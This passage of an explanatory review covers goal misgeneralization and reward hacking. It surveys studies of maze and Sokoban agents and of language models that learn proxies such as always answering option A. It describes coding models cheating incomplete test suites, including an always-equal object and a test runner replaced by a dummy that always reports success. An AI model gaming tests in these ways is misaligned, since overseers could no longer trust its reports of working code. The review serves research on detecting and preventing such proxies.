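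The model also made ordinary mistakes. In one sample it had to evaluate 6 + *u*, requested the value of *u*, received −4 and then gave −4 as the answer. This was a capability failure, because the model requested the right value but got the arithmetic wrong. The needless questions can't be explained in the same way, because the model produced them even for sums it could do.

### How often does it happen by accident?

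These experiments show that the failure can happen, but not how often it happens when nobody is trying to produce it. Koch and colleagues built the training levels for the corner maze and the keys and chests so that a proxy would do well. They did not have to do this for CoinRun, because the coin is always at the end of the original levels. But this pattern is easy to see from a few levels, and they chose to change it in the test.

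The spheres example is better evidence that this kind of failure also arises by accident, but it is a single case, and Shah and colleagues included it because the agent failed. Their collection omits features that other researchers changed without harm, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail.

Shah and colleagues also reinterpret older results from image classification. One program for judging skin lesions was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Another, for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, was more likely to report the disease in images from hospitals with sicker patients. These are further signs that ordinary training data contains misleading cues, although it is debatable whether a classifier that responds to rulers has a goal in the same sense as an agent that finds its way to a corner.

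Outside simple games, it can also be hard to confirm that the training reward was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned to give informative answers regardless of harm because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers, which would mean the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't settle which explanation is right.

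To make a fair estimate, researchers would have to choose the training environments and the changes before knowing which ones cause failures, and also report the changes that cause none. They would also need several training runs for each environment, because the random seed can affect which proxy an agent learns. Each of Koch and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so ten runs in each of 20 environments would take about 6,000 hours of processor time.

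## Does a trained puzzle solver have an objective, or only a set of habits?

The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may have a goal, or it may only repeat whatever earned reward in training. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having a goal when they say that it appears to optimise a different reward from the intended one, but a network with only habits might behave the same way on most levels. The two accounts lead to different predictions about how the agent will act on unfamiliar levels and what researchers should find inside the network.

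### What reward does to a network

The best-known case for habits is Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target". It starts from the fact that training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded moves. Suppose one part of a network that solves sliding-block puzzles detects free squares to the right of the red block, and another detects what is in the way. Training strengthens each part in the situations where it helped. The agent need not end up pursuing reward, or any single aim that applies everywhere. It could instead have a collection of heuristics, each tied to the situations that reinforced it.

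The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* contrasts two positions. Turner holds that the argument that agents aim at reward relies on premises too narrow to apply to more powerful future systems. Gwern replies that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Gwern's position is easiest to accept for an algorithm that learns a model of the puzzle and searches it for the moves with the highest predicted reward, because that algorithm uses reward as a target while it acts.

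Another reply is that training should eventually favour agents that aim at reward. An agent that understands its situation well and does whatever it expects to be rewarded for will earn at least as much reward as one that tries to complete the task, and more wherever the two aims differ. This argument is weak for the puzzles discussed here, because aiming at reward and aiming at solved boards earn the same return.

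The dispute is partly about what an agent might pursue. A puzzle solver could pursue the score, the solved board or a proxy such as the right-hand wall, or it could have only habits. Evidence that it doesn't pursue the score doesn't rule out the others. Hubinger and colleagues had already distinguished what training selects for from what the trained network pursues, so Turner's conclusion about reward is compatible with a network that has a definite goal.

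### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues offer a way to decide from behaviour alone. They compare two explanations of a trajectory, which is the sequence of positions and moves in an episode. In one, an "agent" chose the moves to reach some goal. In the other, a "device" followed a fixed rule that maps each observation to a move. Neither explanation specifies the goal or rule in advance, so the test averages over all the candidates:

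p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d)

Here τ is the trajectory, R is a possible goal, d is a possible device, and η is the prior probability of each goal or device. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average. The same calculation can estimate which goal the agent is pursuing, because it raises the probability of goals under which the observed trajectory is likely.

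The researchers checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid where any accessible square could be the goal. They gave every goal the same prior probability and allowed both agents and devices to make some random moves. A device observed only whether the square directly in front of it was empty, a wall, the start or the goal.

To see how the test works, suppose that all 400 squares are accessible and something moves straight along a row to the right-hand edge. Only one goal in 400 fully explains this path, but a quarter of all devices move right whenever the square ahead is empty. Random moves are equally likely under both explanations, so the device explanation is about 100 times more likely. If the path turns upwards halfway across open floor, a device explains it much less well. A device follows a fixed rule and makes the same move whenever the square ahead is empty, so about half of the moves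 would have to be random, while a single goal square can explain them all.

Langosco and colleagues applied the test to four kinds of path. A lower number in the first two columns means the explanation makes the path more likely.

| Path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
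| Wanders at random from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified the second path as goal-directed and the third as a capability failure, as intended. But the researchers had scripted all four paths, so the test shows only that the formula can separate clear examples of the two failures, not that it gives the right answer for a trained network.

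The result also depends on which devices the test allows. These devices observed one square, while the trained maze agents observed the whole maze. A more complicated device could have a rule for every position, directing it towards the corner, and so behave exactly like a corner-seeking agent. Only a low prior probability would count against such a device in the test. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is hard to define and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

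The straight-line example also suggests that the test might classify CoinRun's "move right" as a device, although a device that observed only one square would probably not get past the monsters. Even if the test clearly classified the network as an agent, we would not know whether it relies on reflexes or search.

### Inside the maze network

Researchers later examined the internals of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which had 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million parameters. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five region at the top right, and by the end of training the network reached it in nearly every episode. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top right instead.

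The informative mazes were those with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the top right. The agent got the cheese in 69.1 percent of these. The researchers fitted a statistical model to 8,000 mazes and used it to predict whether the agent would get the cheese in another 2,000. The model was right 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 69.1 percent for always predicting that the agent would.

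The agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was near the top right and when the path to it from the fork was short. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese also mattered, even after controlling for path length. Discounting gives an agent a reason to prefer a short path, but no reason to care how close the cheese is on the other side of a wall. A heuristic that responds to how close the cheese looks therefore fits this result better than a single goal of getting cheese as soon as possible.

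"Get the cheese or go to the corner" was not a complete description either. In several mazes, the agent settled well below the top-right region. In the model, with the other factors held constant, the agent was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the corner. The researchers had expected the opposite and could not fully explain the result.

The researchers also changed the network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute from each image. A channel is a grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the layout of the image, and several channels halfway through the network seemed to track the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze, the agent's behaviour changed little if the cheese was in the same position in both mazes, but significantly if it was not.

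Setting a single activation in one of these channels to +5.5 often drew the agent to the corresponding place in the maze, even though nothing was there. This worked more reliably for places in the upper right. In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations at every later step. The agent mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right.

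These results are hard to explain if the network only stored a list of turns, because changing one number redirected the agent along a route through the maze. Part of the network works like a destination that can be changed. But how strongly a destination attracts the agent depends on the destination's location, as Turner's account of context-bound heuristics would predict. An agent can evidently have something like a goal that controls its behaviour in only some situations.

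### A network that plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a harder test because its puzzles require planning. The player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. It can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a single bad push, such as one that traps a box in a corner, can make the level unsolvable.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 900,000 levels, each with four boxes and an eight-by-eight playing area. The reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, −0.1 for every step and +10 for solving the level, so a 40-step solution returns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. The network has only 1.29 million parameters and is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. Its three layers run three times before each move. After about two billion steps of training, it solved 99.3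 percent of ordinary test levels and 76.6 percent of a harder set.

The researchers tested whether the network had a plan by training probes, simple statistical models that predict something from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, which way the agent would next push a box from there, if at all. It predicted at least 90 percent of these moves 50 steps in advance.

A probe might detect information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also edited the activations to change the predicted direction. The box then went in the chosen direction 49.3 percent of the time. The edits seemed to work only when the new push would not obviously trap the box. When the researchers counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked, the rate rose to 82.5 percent.

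Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained network of the same design and watched its plans develop over successive rounds of computation. The network built routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until the parts joined, and it worked on several routes at once. In some levels, it first planned a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

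The researchers also built levels with a short and a long route to the same result and edited the plan to favour the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8 percent of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6 percent. Random edits of similar strength had the same effects in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. The plan therefore controls what the agent does over many steps.

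It is less clear whether this counts as search. Taufeeque and Quirke's group tentatively concluded that the network does not generate several complete plans, score them and choose the best, because they could not find a separate score for each plan. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced much of the mechanism through the network's weights. Some weights extend a route by one square, first in a straight line and then around corners. When a route hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and weakens it. When two routes for a box compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

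This group treats the strength of a route's activations as similar to a value function, an estimate of how good an option is, and concludes that the network is a mesa-optimizer. Their presentation, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, repeats the conclusion but describes the value function more cautiously, as "sort of" one. The mechanism consists of simple local rules applied at every square, which could reasonably be called a set of habits. Together, though, these rules find routes through levels the network has never encountered, so describing it as having only an objective or only habits would be incomplete.

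### Walking in circles before a hard level

At the start of some levels, the agent walks in a circle back to the same square without touching a box. Each step lowers its reward by 0.1, and the agent ends up no closer to solving the puzzle. The 2024 study found 13,702 of these cycles in one set of levels, most of them starting within the first five steps.

The extra steps probably give the network time to plan. The plan was less accurate at the start of a cycle than at the same point in other episodes, and it improved faster during the cycle. When the researchers gave the network six "thinking steps" at the start, showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves, about 75 percent of the early cycles disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still decreased, standing still replaced more of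 the walking, while the total time spent in cycles stayed about the same.

This is evidence against a simple habit of hurrying, but weaker evidence against an agent that plans ahead in order to finish quickly, because a Sokoban level ends early only when the agent solves it. Suppose a network solves 70 percent of levels in 36 steps each, and on the rest uses all 120 steps and leaves three boxes on targets. A four-step pause increases its average return if it raises the solve rate by about 1.5 percentage points, and shortens its average episode if it raises the solve rate by about 3.5 points. An agent whose only objective was to finish early would therefore also pause, if pausing raised its solve rate enough.

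More direct evidence comes from inside the network. In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the value carried by a route does not include its length, even though the reward penalises every step. The network usually chooses short routes because they are complete sooner, and the first complete route tends to suppress the others.

The researchers tested this on a level with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They edited the network's starting state so that both routes were two squares from completion, and it chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. Choosing the route that connects first is thus a proxy for choosing the shortest route, and the two normally agree because routes grow one square at a time. In this example, the mistake would add about six pushes and reduce the reward by about 0.6.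 The researchers describe the difference between the proxy and the training reward as benign.

### Partial credit and short-sighted pushes

Six thinking steps also raised the network's success rate by 4.7 percent, with the largest benefit on levels with long solutions. On levels that it could solve only with this extra time, the network without thinking steps put its first box on a target about four steps too early, often where doing so could block the rest of the solution.

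The reward gives the network a reason to place boxes early. Suppose an agent can always put three boxes on targets, but doing so traps the fourth. It receives 3 points for the boxes and loses 12 over the 120 steps, for a return of −9. A more careful approach solves the level in 40 steps with probability p, but otherwise leaves every box off target. Its expected return is

10p − 12(1 − p) = 22p − 12.

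The careful approach is better only if p is above 3/22, or about 14 percent. If the designer removed the rewards for individual boxes and kept the rest, the careful approach would be better at any probability of success. Partial credit therefore favours the short-sighted approach while an agent is still bad at solving levels, as every agent is early in training.

Discounting strengthens this effect. With the discount factor of 0.97 used in training, the +10 bonus for solving the level on the fortieth step is worth about 3.05 at the start, while the +1 reward for a box on the fifth step is worth about 0.89. The bonus is then worth only about three and a half times as much as the box reward, rather than ten times.

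This calculation doesn't prove that partial credit caused the early pushes. Testing that would require training a similar network without the reward for individual boxes. It is also doubtful that the network's goal is to "put boxes on targets quickly". With the same parameters and a little more time, it delays the first push and solves the level, so the early push looks more like the result of an unfinished plan. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the extra time lets the network find a complete solution before it makes an irreversible mistake.

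Bush and colleagues found that their network began to benefit from thinking time as it began to form plans. They saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The more accurately a probe could read a copy's plan, the more extra levels that copy tended to solve when given five thinking steps. A puzzle solver's habits can thus develop into planning during a single training run, so tests of an early copy might not apply to the final one.

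### What larger levels can show

The Sokoban network's original output layer works only on boards of the size used in training. The 2024 study replaced this layer with probes that read the next move from the rest of the network, so the network could play on larger boards without retraining.

| Size of level | Levels solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |
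| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Within the original size limit | 221 of 486 | 45% |

These levels came from a different collection, and some had more than four boxes. The replacement output layer also agreed with the original on only about 78 percent of moves in one set of levels. The low success rates therefore don't measure the planning part of the network alone. The successes still show that the network had not simply memorised how to handle four boxes on a small board.

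Some failures on large boards have a clear mechanical cause. The network could solve a simple zigzag level up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, no matter how much thinking time it had. The later study found that on large boards the signal representing a route faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying some of the network's weights by 1.2 strengthened the signal and let the network solve zigzags up to 25 squares wide, so this was a capability failure.

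The successes are weaker evidence about the goal. They suggest that whatever the network pursues can carry over to larger levels, but getting each box to a target solves those levels, just as it did in training. So a network that aims to solve the whole puzzle and one that only finds a route for each box could both succeed. The second description may be closer, because the later study found that the network processes each box separately instead of representing the whole board in one place.

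The experiments on larger levels measured whether the network solved the puzzles, and they included no test like CoinRun's moved coin. The experiment on the level with two routes comes closest to a test for a wrong goal, but it required editing the network's internal state and examined how the network chose a route, not whether it tried to solve the puzzle.

Even with this much access to the network, its goal is only partly known. The researchers could not assign a clear meaning to 21 of its 96 channels. They also could not explain how it decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes makes it choose a worse plan.

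## Do language-model agents show the same pattern?

The Sokoban network learned its skills, and whatever goal it has, from reward. A language model starts reward training with skills, such as reading a board and doing arithmetic, that it learned from a vast amount of text. Its designer can tell it the goal in words. The model can also write out its reasoning, which sometimes describes the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Starace that tried to steer agents towards the intended goal by describing the task in ordinary language.

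Even so, language models can learn proxies under a correct reward. The clearest case comes from multiple-choice maths. Other experiments use a faulty reward, so they don't demonstrate goal misgeneralization, but some show how much a model can learn about a proxy before acting on it.

Most of these experiments use a training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the algorithm gives each attempt the score

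(reward − group average)/(standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. It can't reinforce a strategy the model never tries, and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward.

### Sokoban with renamed moves

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trained language models on six-by-six Sokoban boards with one box. Some models learned from a correct reward, while others copied worked examples (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers then tested the models with renamed moves, such as "1" instead of "up", or on harder levels. In a "fake" test, the prompt asked for numbers but the game accepted only the original words. The table gives the percentage of levels that a Qwen model solved.

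| Training | Familiar levels | Moves renamed as numbers | Ten-by-ten board, one box | Six-by-six board, two boxes | Fake test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying moves | 98 | 0 | 64 | 35 | 93 |
| Copying reasoning and moves | 100 | 80 | 53 | 57 | 3 |
| Reward, after brief copying | 90 | 69 | 34 | 36 | 0 |

The model that copied moves solved none of the renamed levels but 93 percent in the fake test. It could still plan a solution, but it wrote the old words despite the new instructions. The reward-trained model did not do this, but reward may not be the reason, because the model that copied written reasoning hardly did it either. Lin and colleagues also chose which version of each model to report partly by its success on the altered puzzles, which favours versions that adapt.

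The harder levels mostly show a loss of skill. On the larger board with one box, "put a box on a target" and "put every box on a target" have the same solution, yet the reward-trained model's success rate fell from 90 to 34 percent. With two boxes, a model might also fail because it had learned to stop after the first. To detect this, researchers would have to count how often it placed one box and then stopped trying, because success rates don't record this.

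In other studies of puzzle-trained models, too, a low test score could come from missing skill or from the wrong goal. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), a model trained by reward on small Sokoban boards improved on larger ones. *RAGEN* (2025) describes tests with new symbols or with more boxes on a larger board. *Logic-RL* (2025) measures how often a model still solves a logic puzzle after a small change, such as a change to one character's statement.

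A third possibility is that the model has never experienced the new solution working. In the text puzzles of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), an agent must clear obstacles with tools, such as a torch for an ice wall, but the usual tool may stop working. Across 400 training runs, the number of successful groups of attempts predicted whether the model learned the new action. An agent that keeps holding the torch to the ice might have the right goal but no experience of a better tool.

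Models that the researchers did not train themselves make similar mistakes. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles, and the models often confidently repeated the memorised solution. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models riddles with the trick removed. The models still reasoned as if there were a trick 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for genuine riddles. Neither result shows that reward training caused the habit, since the models could have learned it from text containing the original puzzles.

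### Always choosing option A

The clearest example of goal misgeneralization in a language model comes from Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned 1,266 school maths problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the right answer at option A. The reward was correct for every question, but always choosing A earned it as reliably as solving the problem. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

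After this training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99 percent of the time and got 26 percent of the questions right, about what guessing would get. The same model trained with shuffled answers got 67 percent right. In Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82 to 31 percent, and the share of A answers rose from 26 to 94 percent.

The models' written reasoning shows that they had not forgotten how to do maths, which these scores alone could not rule out. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B had to find the difference in price between two juice boxes. It correctly worked out $11 − $9 = $2, which was option D, and then answered A. A check of the final number in the reasoning found the right value alongside a wrong choice in 19 percent of that model's answers, while a second language model acting as judge put the figure at 66 percent. With shuffled training, the figures were 0 and 6 percent.

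The order of training may have contributed to this split. The models first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally to reason before giving a letter. They may therefore have learned to choose A before their reasoning could affect the choice.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered A 77 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent after shuffled training. The researchers also asked the model for help choosing a career, and one option was to earn money by killing people. The model chose this option in 84 percent of 50 trials when it was A and never when it was B. Swapping the options works like moving the coin in CoinRun, and it shows that the model was choosing by position rather than content.

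Another 200 training steps with shuffled answers fixed some models but not others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the harmful option A in 70 percent of trials. Early goals also persisted in Brown and Young's maze agents.

Larger Qwen2.5 models largely resisted the shortcut, possibly because they already solved most of the training questions. If a model makes eight attempts at each question and each is right 95 percent of the time, all eight will be right for about 66 percent of questions, and those questions provide no training signal for GRPO. At 60 percent accuracy, this happens for fewer than 2 percent of questions, so training has many more opportunities to reinforce the shortcut. Mishra and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they warn that size alone does not determine which models are susceptible.

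### A label that triggers a web search

Always putting the answer at A is an extreme case. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a less obvious cue in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, with access to web search and a Python interpreter. Every factual question carried an irrelevant label, such as a tag resembling a web index entry. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

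When the researchers added the web-index label to easy maths problems, the model searched the web in 40.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.9 percent without the label. Accuracy barely changed, from 84.4 to 83.0 percent, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed the extra searches. This is a mild case because the model acted on the wrong cue but usually still reached the intended goal.

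In separate runs, Yang and colleagues attached labels suggesting computer code to the maths problems, but these labels did not make the model use Python on factual questions. The researchers point out that the model improved greatly at factual questions during training but hardly at all at maths. They conclude that a model forms such a shortcut only for a tool it has learned to use well. The meaning of the label also mattered, since code labels attached to factual questions increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points.

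The habit also depended on how strongly the cue correlated with factual questions. With another cue, an instruction to put the answer inside tags, the habit was absent when 70 percent of the questions carrying the cue were factual and appeared at 80 percent. Yang and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### Safety gridworlds as text

For *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of nine small environments from 2017, as grids of text characters. In five of the environments, the observed reward, which the agent trains on, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In the other four, the two rewards are the same.

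In one environment with a faulty reward, the agent can take a shortcut through a square that is penalized only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always includes the penalty. In another, based on a boat race, the agent earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but the hidden reward measures its progress around the track.

The researchers first tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B without further training. In the supervisor environment, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. In the boat race, it moved back and forth over one arrow and scored 9.4 on the observed reward and 12.7 on the hidden one. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3, which reasons at length before each move, completed laps, with an observed reward of 24.1 and a hidden reward of 48.4.

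Çağatan and Zhao call GPT-5-mini's behaviour reward hacking. But their prompts did not tell the models the goal or show them any rewards, so moving back and forth might reflect confusion. Moving back and forth also earned less observed reward than completing laps. When the researchers told the other version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0, but it still did worse than the Thinking version did without being told.

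The researchers then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows results for the two largest in the environments with faulty rewards.

| Environment and model size | Observed reward before → after | Hidden reward before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 → about 25* | −56 → about 10* |
| Supervisor, 14 billion† | −63 → about 40 | −63 → about 25 |
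| Boat race, 7 billion | −24 → about 22 | −23 → about 0 |
| Boat race, 14 billion† | −35 → about 22 | −29 → about 0 |

*Two of three runs; the third stalled. †Training stopped before the results had settled.

Training created a gap between the two rewards in every case. It also raised the hidden reward, because the untrained models were so bad at these tasks that learning to move purposefully increased both rewards. In the supervisor environment, the gap was about 15 points at both model sizes, so the larger model did more of what the designer wanted but still exploited the missing penalty. The smaller models also learned to take the shortcut, and their hidden reward stayed near zero.

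In the boat race, the trained models settled on the loop even though it earned slightly less than the 24.1 that Qwen3 earned by completing laps. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models found the loop immediately and never tried a full lap, so GRPO had no successful lap to reinforce.

Two environments with correct rewards gave different results. The first tests how an agent copes with changes to the level, and training worked at all four model sizes. In the second, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without walking into the water. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned to head for the water, which ends the episode. One 14-billion-parameter run learned to reach the goal, but the others did not do so reliably.

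As with the exit button in the four-piece puzzle, a weak solver can do better by ending the episode early. If reaching the goal earns 45 points, walking into the water after three steps loses 3, and wandering until the 50-step limit loses 50, a model does better by trying for the goal only if it succeeds more than about 49 percent of the time. Çağatan and Zhao also think the models mistook water for the goal, since both end the episode. Either way, walking into the water isn't goal misgeneralization, because the models already scored poorly in training.

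### Learning about a faulty test before exploiting it

A language model may learn how to exploit a reward well before it does so regularly. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used a faulty reward to train models to write programs. The reward came from an incomplete set of tests, which a program could pass by cheating in any of three ways. One was to return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. A complete set of tests, not used for this reward, measured whether the programs worked.

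The researchers looked for three abilities: judging whether a program is correct, predicting whether the faulty tests will accept it, and explaining how to exploit the difference. They searched the models' written reasoning for signs of these abilities and asked each saved version of a model direct questions about the same set of programs. Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. The researchers also looked for matching patterns in the models' internal activations.

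On the direct questions, the three abilities emerged at about steps 27, 47 and 103 of training. The model began cheating regularly, in at least a quarter of attempts, at about step 164. The share of cheating programs for which it showed all three abilities passed 35 percent about 40 steps earlier.

The combined score also predicted later cheating better than current behaviour alone did. Twenty steps later, high-scoring versions that had cheated less than 5 percent of the time were cheating in 37 percent of attempts, compared with 25 percent for low-scoring versions that had cheated 15 to 30 percent of the time.

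The models' explanations also changed. At step 40, they defended 82 percent of a fixed set of cheating programs as correct. By step 200, they defended 14 percent and acknowledged that 74 percent were wrong. Unlike a maze agent, these models can reveal their proxy in words, but their written reasoning left out about a third of the exploit knowledge they showed when asked directly.

This knowledge is more like a skill than a goal, since a careful code reviewer also needs to spot programs that pass bad tests but don't work. When Beigi and colleagues replaced the faulty reward with a correct one, cheating fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps, while the combined score stayed at about 73 percent. After 80 steps, they restored the faulty reward, and regular cheating returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained knowledge may explain the quick return, but so may the models'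 earlier practice at cheating.

### What else do models learn from cheating?

Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, asked whether exploiting faulty rewards changes a model more broadly. They trained the large models Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on many kinds of exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before doing so. In one case, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

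Both models also cheated more often in new environments, but the increase was uneven. The models often tried the first exploit they came up with and then gave up, even when a little searching would have found an easy one. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have increased cheating more evenly. They conclude that the models mostly learned a collection of tricks and a tendency to use them, which fits the view that training strengthens habits tied to particular situations. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more consistent.

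Partway through training, the researchers added an emphatic instruction telling the models never to cheat. Cheating declined briefly, then returned because it still earned more reward.

The trained models showed almost no other misbehaviour, such as sabotage or malicious advice. Beigi and colleagues, by contrast, found that their combined score explained 77 percent of the variation in misaligned answers to questions unrelated to coding. Both results can hold if misaligned answers varied with the score but remained rare. The two studies also differed in their models and in the range of possible exploits.

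IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports broader transfer from four training games. Models that learned one exploit often found others more quickly, and models trained on their outputs also cheated more. Three of the games had faulty scoring, such as rewarding a model for claiming its answers were correct when audits were rare. In the fourth, which is closer to goal misgeneralization, harmful and harmless requests came in different writing styles, and the models learned to respond to the style instead of judging whether a request was harmful.

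## How can a proxy be exposed or prevented before the agent is deployed?

A designer can expose a proxy by testing the agent on levels where the proxy and the intended goal require different moves, and can often prevent it by training on such levels. This is fairly easy once somebody has thought of the proxy, but much harder otherwise.

### Listing the rival objectives

A good first step is to list whatever stays the same across the training levels. In the four-piece puzzle, the fixed starting position suggests the proxy "move every piece once", and the single way to end an episode early suggests "finish quickly". The list should also include anything the agent needs to reach its goal, such as keys.

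If researchers have measured how strongly a network learns each feature, a model like Brown and Young's can suggest which rival objectives are most likely. Other tools generate candidates from the agent's behaviour. A thesis from Utrecht University, *Detecting and Mitigating Goal Misgeneralisation with Logical Interpretability Tools*, uses rule induction, which searches for rules that fit a set of observations, to produce several explanations of what an agent does. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes using a language model to look for situations where a policy is likely to fail. None of these methods can guarantee that the list of candidates includes the objective the agent has learned.

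### Boards that separate the rivals

The table compares three objectives on the version of the four-piece puzzle with a penalty of 0.1 per move. Some of the test boards have an exit button. An agent that aims to move every piece is assumed to do so in random order.

| Test board | Solve the board | Move every piece once | End the episode quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces off target, no exit (as in training) | Moves all four | Moves all four | Moves all four |
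| One piece off target, no exit | Moves that piece | Starts with that piece 1 time in 4 | Moves that piece |
| Four pieces off target, exit | Moves all four | Moves all four | Presses the exit |
| One piece off target, exit | Moves that piece | Starts with that piece 1 time in 4 | Moves that piece or presses the exit |
| Two pieces off target, exit | Moves those two | Starts with those two 1 time in 6 | Presses the exit |

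Only one board in the table, the one with two pieces off target and an exit, separates all three objectives. A board with one piece off target exposes an agent that moves every piece, but not one that hurries to end the episode, because solving the board is also the fastest way to end it. Adding an exit to this board barely helps, since pressing the exit also takes one move. With four pieces off target and an exit, the hurrying agent leaves, but the agent that moves every piece solves the board, so this board doesn't expose it.

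The tester should record the agent's first moves as well as its score. An agent that moves every piece in random order solves a quarter of the one-piece boards by chance, because the episode ends if it starts with the right piece. An agent that always works from left to right solves one of the four one-piece boards, so that board alone would mislead a tester.

An agent that takes the exit may also just be a weak solver. With two pieces off target, leaving earns more than staying for any agent that solves fewer than about 47 percent of such boards. An agent that does none of the things in the table may lack the skill for the new board or have a goal that isn't on the list.

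### Why high scores on new levels are not enough

Testing an agent on new levels of the same kind as its training levels shows whether it has memorised the training levels. If several objectives require the same moves on the new levels, the test can't reveal which of them the agent has learned.

Suppose a tester thinks the agent is equally likely to be a solver or an agent that tries to move every piece. Both would score perfectly on boards with all four pieces off target, so 10,000 perfect scores on those boards leave the odds at 1 to 1. On a board with one piece off target, a solver always starts with the right piece, while the other agent does so a quarter of the time. If the agent starts correctly on four such boards, the odds in favour of the solver rise to 4⁴ to 1, or 256 to 1.

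The maze experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirm that ordinary scores can hide a proxy objective. In both of their mazes with cheese, every training method produced agents that earned high returns on ordinary levels, including those that pursued the proxy when the cheese was somewhere else.

In a more revealing test, the researchers kept the walls and the mouse's starting position fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares. A map of the results showed where each agent could reliably get the cheese. Some agents that did well overall were unreliable when the cheese was in certain squares, which an average score would have hidden.

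### Training against the largest shortfall

Once a test exposes a proxy, the designer can add similar levels to training. In CoinRun, moving the coin in just 2 percent of the training levels produced a large improvement. But the designer then needs new test levels, because good results on levels used in training are no longer independent evidence. The designer also has to think of moving the coin before any of this is possible.

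Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a training method that doesn't require anyone to identify the proxy beforehand. It uses minimax expected regret, a rule from decision theory that Savage discussed in 1951. Instead of the highest average return, the rule looks for the policy whose largest possible regret is as small as possible:

min over policies π of [max over level distributions Λ of G(π; Λ)],

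where G is the policy's expected regret.

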